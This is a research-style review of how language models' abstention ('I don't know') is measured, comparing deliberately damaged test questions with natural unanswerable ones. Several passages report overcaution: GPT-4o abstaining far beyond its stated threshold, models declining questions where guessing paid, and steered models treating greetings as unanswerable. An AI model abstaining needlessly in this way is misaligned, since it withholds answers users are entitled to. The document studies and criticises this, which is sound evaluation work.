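Splitting the task into three prompts helped. The first asked for an answer, the second asked how likely that answer was to be right, and the third asked whether to submit it under the scoring rule. The table shows the average scores of six models when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. A perfect score is 1, and always abstaining scores 0.

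| Question set | Penalty not mentioned | Penalty stated | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |

Stating the penalty barely changed the scores. Separate prompts raised them a lot, but always abstaining would still have scored higher than the average model on two of the three sets. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed separate prompts to do much better on GPQA. But when the penalty for errors was low, separate prompts lowered the average scores because the models abstained on questions where even a random guess would have raised the expected score. Wu and colleagues suggest not offering the option to abstain in such cases.

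Despite these results, there is good evidence that models have some usable sense of their own confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) adjusted the activations of Gemma 3 27B to make it more or less confident. Its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% at the highest confidence setting to 66.5% at the lowest.

They also gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four choices each. When it had to answer, it got 637 right and 363 wrong. The researchers then added an abstain choice and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. This time GPT-4o got 300 right and 134 wrong, and abstained on 566. That is 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

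In another experiment, the researchers told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold as written. According to their fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

stated threshold ≈ 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction would be undecided only at a threshold of 80%, and would clearly answer at 46%.

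GPT-4o was therefore much too cautious by the stated rule, unlike the models that ignored heavy penalties in Wu and colleagues' study. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference. GPT-4o's instructions produced few abstentions in Gemma, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how prompt wording affects abstention. The main tests used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. The prompt stated a threshold and a scoring rule that rewarded the model for following it. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%.

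The threshold had almost no effect. With the added line, raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the models abstained 5.5 points less at the higher threshold, when they should have abstained more. A tester who looked only at the jump from 20% to 91% might have concluded that the models were following the scoring rule.

Larger models seem to respond more to the stated threshold. Moon reports a 2026 finding by Kalai and colleagues that four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four scored worse than a system that always abstained.

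One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon made the models answer every question, used a true-or-false check to estimate the chance that each answer was right, and withheld the answers that fell below the threshold. Raising the threshold reliably lowers coverage.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% |
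| 90% | 4% | 89% |

Correcting the estimates requires labelled questions, which here came from the test set itself. When Moon corrected them with TriviaQA questions and then tested on PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, the system at a 75% threshold did worse than if it had always abstained. A tester who uses an external threshold should therefore recalibrate it for each new kind of question.

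A test of abstention should include at least two penalties for errors and several wordings of the instructions, to show whether the model abstains more when the penalty is higher and whether that holds when the wording changes. Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds, and it answered about 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When asked to keep its reply to a few words, it answered over 93%.

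### When few questions are unanswerable

Most tests with damaged questions use equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but users may ask far fewer unanswerable ones. Suppose a rule decides correctly on 90% of each kind. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions when half are unanswerable and when 5% are.

| | 500 unanswerable | 50 unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Justified abstentions | 450 | 45 |
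| Needless abstentions | 50 | 95 |
| Share of abstentions that are justified | 90% | 32% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 50 | 5 |
| Total decision errors | 100 | 100 |
| Decision errors if the system always answered | 500 | 50 |

With the even mix, the rule makes a fifth as many errors as a system that always answers. When only 5% of the questions are unanswerable, the same rule makes twice as many errors as that system, and only 45 of its 140 abstentions are justified. There are now 19 answerable questions for every unanswerable one, so even a low rate of needless abstention produces many errors.

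More generally, let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, r the share of those on which the rule abstains, and f the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. The share of abstentions that are justified is then

ru / (ru + f(1 − u)).

If u is 5% and r is 90%, f has to be about 0.5% for 90% of the abstentions to be justified. That is five needless abstentions in 950 answerable questions. A test with 100 original questions is much too small to check this, because a rule with an f several times higher could easily make no needless abstentions on it.

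In the MedAbstain test, Qwen2.5-14B abstained on 21.4% of the questions with a missing fact and 13.1% of the originals. By the formula, if 5% of the questions it received were missing a key fact, and the questions were otherwise like those in the test, only about 8% of its abstentions would be on the incomplete ones.

A rule that causes many needless abstentions may still be worth using. In the example with 50 unanswerable questions, the rule prevents 45 unsupported answers but causes 95 needless abstentions. This is worthwhile if an unsupported answer does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless abstention, which seems likely for a drug dose but not for a film recommendation. The harm of a needless abstention also depends on what the system does next. Asking the user to confirm one detail does much less harm than ending the conversation.

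A tester should therefore report the abstention rates on original and damaged questions separately, rather than combining them into one accuracy figure. Anyone using the rule can then put those rates into the formula with their own estimate of how many questions will be unanswerable.

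## Whether damaged questions resemble the questions that go wrong in practice

A system that abstains on 90% of damaged questions may still serve its users badly, because nobody damages users' questions on purpose. People misremember names, leave out details and ask about things their documents don't cover. They also ask many sound questions that the model gets wrong. Natural risk is the chance of error on questions nobody has tampered with, from users or a benchmark, while injected risk is the chance of error on questions a tester has damaged.

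A tester who uses injected risk as a guide to natural risk relies on at least one of these claims:

- Damaged questions look like the natural questions that call for abstention.
- A rule trained on damaged questions catches natural errors.
- Damaged questions rank models in the same order as natural ones would.

Training on damaged questions might improve a rule for when to abstain even if those questions look nothing like real ones, and a test that is too easy for every model might still rank them correctly. Shen and Kejriwal acknowledge that their risk injection functions capture only some of the risks in real use, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that RefusalBench's synthetic defects may miss real ones.

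### Why real questions have no answer

The people who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions had the paragraph in front of them, whereas someone searching the web writes a question without knowing the answer. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, studied two datasets of such questions. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and TyDi QA of questions from native speakers of 11 languages. In both, annotators later looked for the answer in a single Wikipedia article. They marked the question unanswerable if the article didn't contain the answer or spread it over several paragraphs. They gave this label to about half of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% of those in TyDi QA.

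Asai and Choi re-examined 450 questions from Natural Questions that every annotator had called unanswerable. The last column of the table roughly matches the kinds of damage described in earlier sections.

| Why there was no answer | Share | Example | Nearest kind of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or badly formed query | 38% | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | Dropping a phrase the question needs |
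| Short fact missing from the article | 25% | When a television series came out on DVD | Deleting the sentence with the answer |
| Needs a long explanation | 20% | How two breeds of mountain dog differ | None |
| Annotators overlooked the answer | 8% | Who played a character's girlfriend in *Independence Day* | Failed damage, where the answer survives |
| Needs facts from several places | 6% | How many Indian states have an international border | Deleting one of several facts |
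| False premise | 3% | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 (none did) | Adding a false assumption |

About 59% of these questions were sound, and nearly all of the sound ones had an answer somewhere. If abstaining on them was right, it was only because of the article supplied. A chatbot without that article should try to answer most of them.

The mix is different in SQuAD 2.0, where half of the questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled relied on a swapped name or number, an antonym or a negation. According to Asai and Choi, Yatskar found in 2019 that SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions mostly imitate a confused questioner who uses made-up names or contradicts the text. The closest category among naturally occurring questions is the false premise, which accounts for 3% of the Natural Questions sample and between 0% and 6% in the five TyDi QA languages that Asai and Choi examined.

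The natural datasets also differ. In the TyDi QA languages, missing facts account for 50% to 74% of the unanswerable questions and badly formed queries for only 2% to 14%. No single mix of damage is realistic for every system, so a tester should look at what goes wrong for that system's users. Web searches from before 2020 are also an imperfect guide to chatbot use, because chatbot users tend to write more and can answer a follow-up question.

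Some natural questions look as if a script had damaged them. One person asked Google "which of the following would result in an snp?", apparently after copying an exam question without its choices.

### Natural questions have giveaways too

A common worry is that a rule can recognise damaged questions by surface signs, as it can with the blank prompts in No-Question. Asai and Choi checked natural questions for such signs by training a classifier that saw the question but not the article. The table shows the percentage of questions each method correctly labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

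| Dataset | Always choosing the commoner label | Question alone | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

Asai and Choi find the 63% for SQuAD 2.0 surprisingly low and suggest that its writers made their unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones. But the SQuAD 2.0 classifier started from a lower baseline. Using the question alone improves on the baseline by 13.8 percentage points on Natural Questions, 12.0 on TyDi QA and 13.0 on SQuAD 2.0, so the clues in the questions are about equally strong in all three datasets.

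In Natural Questions, the signs included vague wording, phrases such as "the following", and requests for lists such as the "top 10 air defense systems in the world". A rule could learn to abstain on any question that begins with "top 10", even when the user's documents contain such a list.

The datasets differ much more once the system can read the text. Part of the gap comes from the task, since a Natural Questions article has 131 paragraphs on average and a SQuAD 2.0 question comes with only one. The systems tested on the two datasets also differed. The natural labels are less certain too. Two annotators agreed only 78.9% of the time on whether a Natural Questions item was answerable, so the system's 82.5% may be close to the best possible score. A rule that scores 94% on written questions can therefore be expected to score lower on natural ones, even if it works equally well.

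The natural questions that the system most often mistook for answerable were ones a careful tester might have invented. It made this mistake on 24.1% of the questions whose short answer was missing, compared with 7.2% of the badly formed queries. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life", it had an article about a different song, "My Life", and confidently answered Billy Joel. SQuAD 2.0's question writers aimed for this kind of tempting wrong answer, so their questions are hard for the same reason as these natural ones.

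### Passages that are on topic but don't help

Search systems return the passages closest to the question, so a passage that lacks the answer is usually still on topic, which makes the gap harder to notice. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to handle such passages from much cruder damage.

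They trained T5-XL, an older language model, on questions paired with useful passages and on questions paired with randomly chosen ones. The correct output for the random pairings was "unanswerable". Neeman and colleagues had proposed this method in 2022. Like Wrong-Question, it pairs a question with material that belongs to another question, in this case a passage.

They then tested the model on two harder kinds of passage, which ChatGPT wrote. For the question of who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, one passage praised the actor's performance without giving a name. Another mentioned the actor, Jack Gleeson, walking through Dublin after retiring, but left out the role. The table shows how often the model abstained.

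| Training | Random passage | On topic, without the answer | Names the answer in another context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The first model would have looked almost perfect if tested only on random passages. It had probably learned to check whether the passage was on topic. Adding SQuAD 2.0's questions to the training data removed the failure, even though crowdworkers had invented those questions and ChatGPT's passages are a different kind of text. Training questions evidently can be useful without coming from real users, as long as they share what makes the real cases difficult, in this case a passage on the right subject.

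The 99.9% score is probably too optimistic for real searches. ChatGPT was told to discuss the question without giving the answer, and the passage about King Joffrey contains no name that a model could wrongly pick. A real search result might name five other actors. Every question in these tests was also unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. The tests lacked a control set of ChatGPT passages that do contain the answer.

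In another experiment, Abdumalikov and colleagues had ChatGPT write passages that discussed the question and then mentioned the right answer without connecting the two. A model with no training in abstention gave that answer 70.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, the model gave the replacement 60.2% of the time. They take the difference as a sign of confirmation bias, meaning that the model is more likely to give answers it has already learned. The bias looks real but fairly small, since the model usually gave whatever answer of the right type the passage offered.

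This matters for judging natural cases because *Sufficient Context* found that models are often right even when the retrieved text is insufficient. A user would welcome those answers, but the text didn't support them, and the same habit of answering without support would produce a wrong answer whenever the passage mentioned the wrong person.

### The trained rule on undamaged questions

Shen and Kejriwal test most directly whether a rule trained on damaged questions catches natural errors. They ran their trained classifier, Deciding when to Decide (DwD), on the original questions alone to measure composite risk.

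The table shows the share of wrong answers (the specificity) and the share of right answers (1 minus the sensitivity) that DwD withheld when trained on Wrong-Question damage.

| Model | Answers withheld | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Wrong | 58.0% | 68.4% | 57.6% | 53.1% | 59.3% |
| RoBERTa | Right | 7.2% | 4.1% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
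| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wrong | 12.0% | 5.4% | 20.6% | 23.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Right | 8.8% | 4.6% | 17.4% | 24.2% | 13.8% |

The RoBERTa result is good evidence that some of what the rule learned from damaged questions carries over to questions the model gets wrong. The training labels recorded only whether a question was damaged, not whether RoBERTa answered it correctly, but the rule still withheld wrong answers nearly five times as often as right ones. Two simpler rules trained on the same damage did far worse. The calibrator withheld 40% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones, and the rule based on the spread of confidence withheld 32% and 29%.

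Suppose RoBERTa gets 85 of 100 questions right. At the average rates, DwD would withhold about 9 of RoBERTa's 15 wrong answers and 10 or 11 of the 85 right ones. The error rate among the answers given would fall from 15% to a little under 8%.

If RoBERTa gets 15% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, the rates in the table imply a coverage of about 86%, with 68% of the wrong answers withheld. But when Shen and Kejriwal describe how errors change with coverage, they report that only 3.3% of incorrect instances are withheld at 85% coverage. The two figures may measure different things, but they are hard to reconcile, and the RoBERTa result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

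With GPT-3.5, the rule barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. It withheld an average of (12.0 + 5.4 + 20.6 + 23.1) / 4, or 15.3%, of wrong answers, and the same calculation for right answers gives 13.8%. If GPT-3.5 gets 70 of 100 questions right, the rule would withhold about 5 wrong answers and 10 right ones, lowering the error rate only from 30% to 29.6%. The version trained on No-Right-Answer damage did slightly worse than chance, withholding 24% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones.

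Shen and Kejriwal's conclusion that DwD "generalizes well" to GPT-3.5 rests on their flawed relative risk ratio, and the rates in the table don't support it. But the rates don't prove that damaged questions are useless for GPT-3.5 either, because the experiment switched from damaged to undamaged questions and from RoBERTa to GPT-3.5 at the same time. The rule had learned from confidence scores that came directly from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on each benchmark. GPT-3.5 gave its scores in reply to a prompt, and Shen and Kejriwal call such estimates rough. A score of 0.8 from GPT-3.5 may therefore mean something quite different from a score of 0.8 from RoBERTa.

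On each benchmark in the table, the rule withheld nearly the same share of both models' right answers, and a similar share of GPT-3.5's wrong ones. This may be because the rule relied mainly on features of the question, such as its length and its similarity to the choices, which don't depend on whether GPT-3.5 can answer it correctly. Training DwD on GPT-3.5's own scores would test this.

Shen and Kejriwal caution that DwD may detect ambiguity instead of answerability, and this caveat would apply to any model. Their examples fit the caveat. One PIQA question asks how to make a funnel, and the choices are to cut a plastic bottle in half and use either the top or the bottom. Both models chose the top, and the rule withheld the answer both times. The choices differ by a single word, so they look about equally related to the question, and the rule may have treated that similarity as a sign of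 damage.

In another question, the choices differed over whether to take a steak out of warm or cold storage before seasoning it. GPT-3.5 chose wrongly, and the rule accepted its answer. The question looks undamaged, and the mistake comes entirely from the model's faulty knowledge of steak.

### Questions that are only too hard

The steak question illustrates an objection to the method. Damaged sets label each question answerable or unanswerable. Many natural errors fit neither group as the tester intends them, because the question is sound but the model can't answer it. If the tester labels every original question "answer", training will push the rule to let these errors through.

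RoBERTa's results suggest that training on damaged questions can still help with such questions, but GPT-3.5's results suggest that this benefit is fragile. Arora and colleagues tested the opposite direction by training a model on mathematics problems, none of them damaged. The model also became more cautious on AbstentionBench. Some of that caution may come from the prompt, which at the most cautious setting included the instruction to "be quite careful and avoid guessing".

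The two kinds of abstention have different causes, even when they produce the same "I don't know". In Arora and colleagues' examples, the model gave up because it couldn't recall a technique or had found a mistake in its own working. When a question asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight, the obstacle is the missing weight rather than a missing technique. Users should know which problem they have, so they can either supply the missing fact or turn to a stronger model or a human expert.

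A tester can add a third label by running the model several times on each original question. Questions the model gets right every time are labelled "answer", and those it usually gets wrong are labelled "abstain: too hard". Damaged questions are labelled "abstain: information missing". The tester has to relabel the "too hard" group for each new model, so this approach takes more work than only damaging questions.

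### Ordinary conversation

Users also send messages that aren't questions of fact, and a test set of only original and damaged questions can't reveal problems with these messages. Lim and colleagues found a clear example while steering the activations of three open models. They compared each model's activations on answerable and unanswerable questions in three datasets, which were SQuAD 2.0, a set of mathematics problems and a set of questions with false premises. They then extracted the main pattern common to the three differences and added it to the activations while the model ran.

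The pattern worked as intended on questions outside those sets, raising abstention from 0–44% to 88–98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about fast-changing facts. But the researchers also tried it on 50 conversational openers, such as "Hey man, what's up?" Llama 3.1 8B normally replied, "Not much, just here to help". With the pattern added, it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context.

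Abstention on these openers rose from 14% to 90% for Llama, from 8% to 86% for Gemma 3 12B and from 8% to 64% for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen's rate is low partly because 13 of its 50 replies were garbled and didn't count as abstentions. Adding a random pattern of the same strength left the rate at 10% or less, so the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the models.

A deployed rule would behave differently, because Lim and colleagues applied the pattern to every message, at a strength chosen to make the models abstain on questions they would normally answer. A system that first checks whether a message needs an abstention might leave small talk alone. The experiment still casts doubt on whether the pattern represents missing or faulty information, even though it came from three quite different collections of unanswerable questions. Lim and colleagues suggest that it reflects a broader tendency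 to withhold a response.

Testers can guard against this with little effort by running the rule on a few hundred everyday messages, such as greetings, thank-yous and requests for a poem, and checking whether it abstains when there is no reason to. The training data should also include such messages, labeled "answer".

### Whether damaged questions rank models correctly

A developer choosing between models may not care about the exact abstention rate, as long as the model that does best on damaged questions also does best with users. The invented example below shows how to check whether it does. Each score is the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus its rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

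| Model | Damaged questions | Rank | Natural questions | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 78 | 2 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 66 | 3 | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 41 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. With n models and squared differences that add up to D, it is

1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation here is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. All five models do much better on the damaged questions than they would in practice, but the same two models are the best in both cases.

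AbstentionBench contains both damaged and unedited questions, so it offers some evidence on whether results for one kind carry over to the other. Kirichenko and colleagues found that no model led on every dataset. For example, OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, but GPT-4o did better on average.

The relation between accuracy and abstention also differed between datasets. More accurate models tended to abstain better on GSM8K-Abstain, where the researchers had deleted information needed to solve mathematics problems, but worse on FreshQA, where models should abstain because the answers changed after their training. A developer who tested only on the damaged mathematics problems would tend to favour models that handle outdated knowledge badly.

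Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar split when they followed Tülu 3, an openly documented training process, as it turned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B into a chat model. Abstention improved on most kinds of question but got worse on questions with missing context, which include AbstentionBench's deliberately damaged questions. Someone testing only on that group would have concluded that the training made abstention worse. Some of the improvement on other questions may be misleading, because Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, a collection that also supplies several of the AbstentionBench datasets.

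These comparisons can't show that the damage itself changes how the models rank. GSM8K-Abstain and FreshQA differ in both subject and origin, and models might rank differently even on undamaged mathematics and news questions. Many of the models also scored too close together to rank with confidence. Of the 20 tested, 11 had an average recall between 63% and 71%, and errors by the model that judged the responses could easily change their order.

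A fairer comparison would rank models on damaged and natural questions from the same subject, then check whether those two rankings agree more closely than rankings from two different subjects do. Until someone makes that comparison for the task at hand, a developer should treat a model's lead on damaged questions as a reason to test it further, not to choose it.

### Why testers still use damaged questions

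Natural questions have serious problems too, including wrong labels. Asai and Choi looked only at questions that annotators had unanimously called unanswerable, and 8% of the Natural Questions sample had an answer in the article. In the five TyDi QA languages, the figure ranged from 1% in Korean to 18% in Bengali. Labels from SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers are about as accurate, and those from a program such as TreeCut can be more accurate.

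Kirichenko and colleagues considered including a version of Natural Questions in AbstentionBench but dropped it after finding that many of the supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without the accompanying text. Labels on naturally occurring questions can also become outdated. For example, a question about a DVD's release date becomes answerable once the studio announces the date.

Damaging questions on purpose also makes it easier to see why a model fails. Natural unanswerable questions differ from answerable ones in subject, wording and difficulty, and any of these could explain why a model responds to them differently. An original question and its damaged version can differ in a single sentence, as in Li and Gu's payphone problem. Abdumalikov and colleagues could separate a model's memory from its tendency to pick any suitable name only because they controlled which name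 the passage contained.

Damaging questions also takes less work than finding unanswerable ones among those users ask. If 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, people have to check about 10,000 to find 500. A script can damage 500 questions in seconds, although checking them takes longer.

These are strong reasons to use damaged questions to find faults and compare explanations. But they give no reason to expect the error rate on damaged questions to match the rate in use, which only natural questions can measure.

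### A study that would test all three claims

A single study could test all of this for a particular system, such as an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. It would start with 10,000 questions from the system's logs. Two people would independently label each question as answerable from the documents, unanswerable or unclear. They would also search for overlooked answers and, if there were none, record why. If 5% of the questions were unanswerable, the study would have about 500 of them.

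The researchers would then damage 500 of the answerable questions, using each type of damage as often as it occurs in the natural cases. If a quarter of the natural cases lacked a fact, for instance, a quarter of the damaged questions would too. Two people would also check every damaged question, so that both sets had labels of similar quality.

The researchers would train a classifier to tell damaged questions from natural unanswerable ones, then test it on new examples. Accuracy near 50% would mean that it found no useful difference. If accuracy were higher, the researchers would need to check which differences the classifier was using, because some, such as typos in the natural questions, would matter less than others, such as passages that were always off topic in the damaged ones.

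Next, they would train one version of an abstention rule on damaged questions and another on natural ones, keeping the model the same. They would test both on natural questions left out of training. Each rule would use a threshold that made it decline 2% of the questions that the model would answer correctly, since otherwise the more cautious rule would look better. Suppose that an untrained rule catches 20% of the natural unanswerable questions, the rule trained on damage catches 55%, and the rule trained on natural questions catches 70%. Damage would then provide

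(55 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 70%

of the benefit of natural training. The researchers would repeat the calculation for sound questions that the model gets wrong, where the figure could be much lower, and count needless abstentions on everyday conversation separately.

Another test would apply the rule to a second model, first unchanged and then retrained on that model's confidence scores. If only the retrained version worked, the cause of the failure would be moving the rule between models. If neither worked, the damage to the questions would be the more likely cause. Shen and Kejriwal's experiment with GPT-3.5 could not distinguish these explanations.

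Finally, the researchers would run at least 15 models on both sets and calculate the rank correlation. Model rankings would differ somewhat even between two sets of natural questions, so the researchers would also split the natural questions randomly in half and calculate the correlation between the halves as a baseline. If that baseline were 0.85, a correlation of 0.8 between damaged and natural questions would be close to the highest they could expect.

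The models should differ widely in ability. With 500 unanswerable questions and abstention rates near 50%, a difference between two models of less than about six percentage points could plausibly be chance. A group of nearly equal models would therefore produce a low correlation even if the damaged questions were a perfect substitute.
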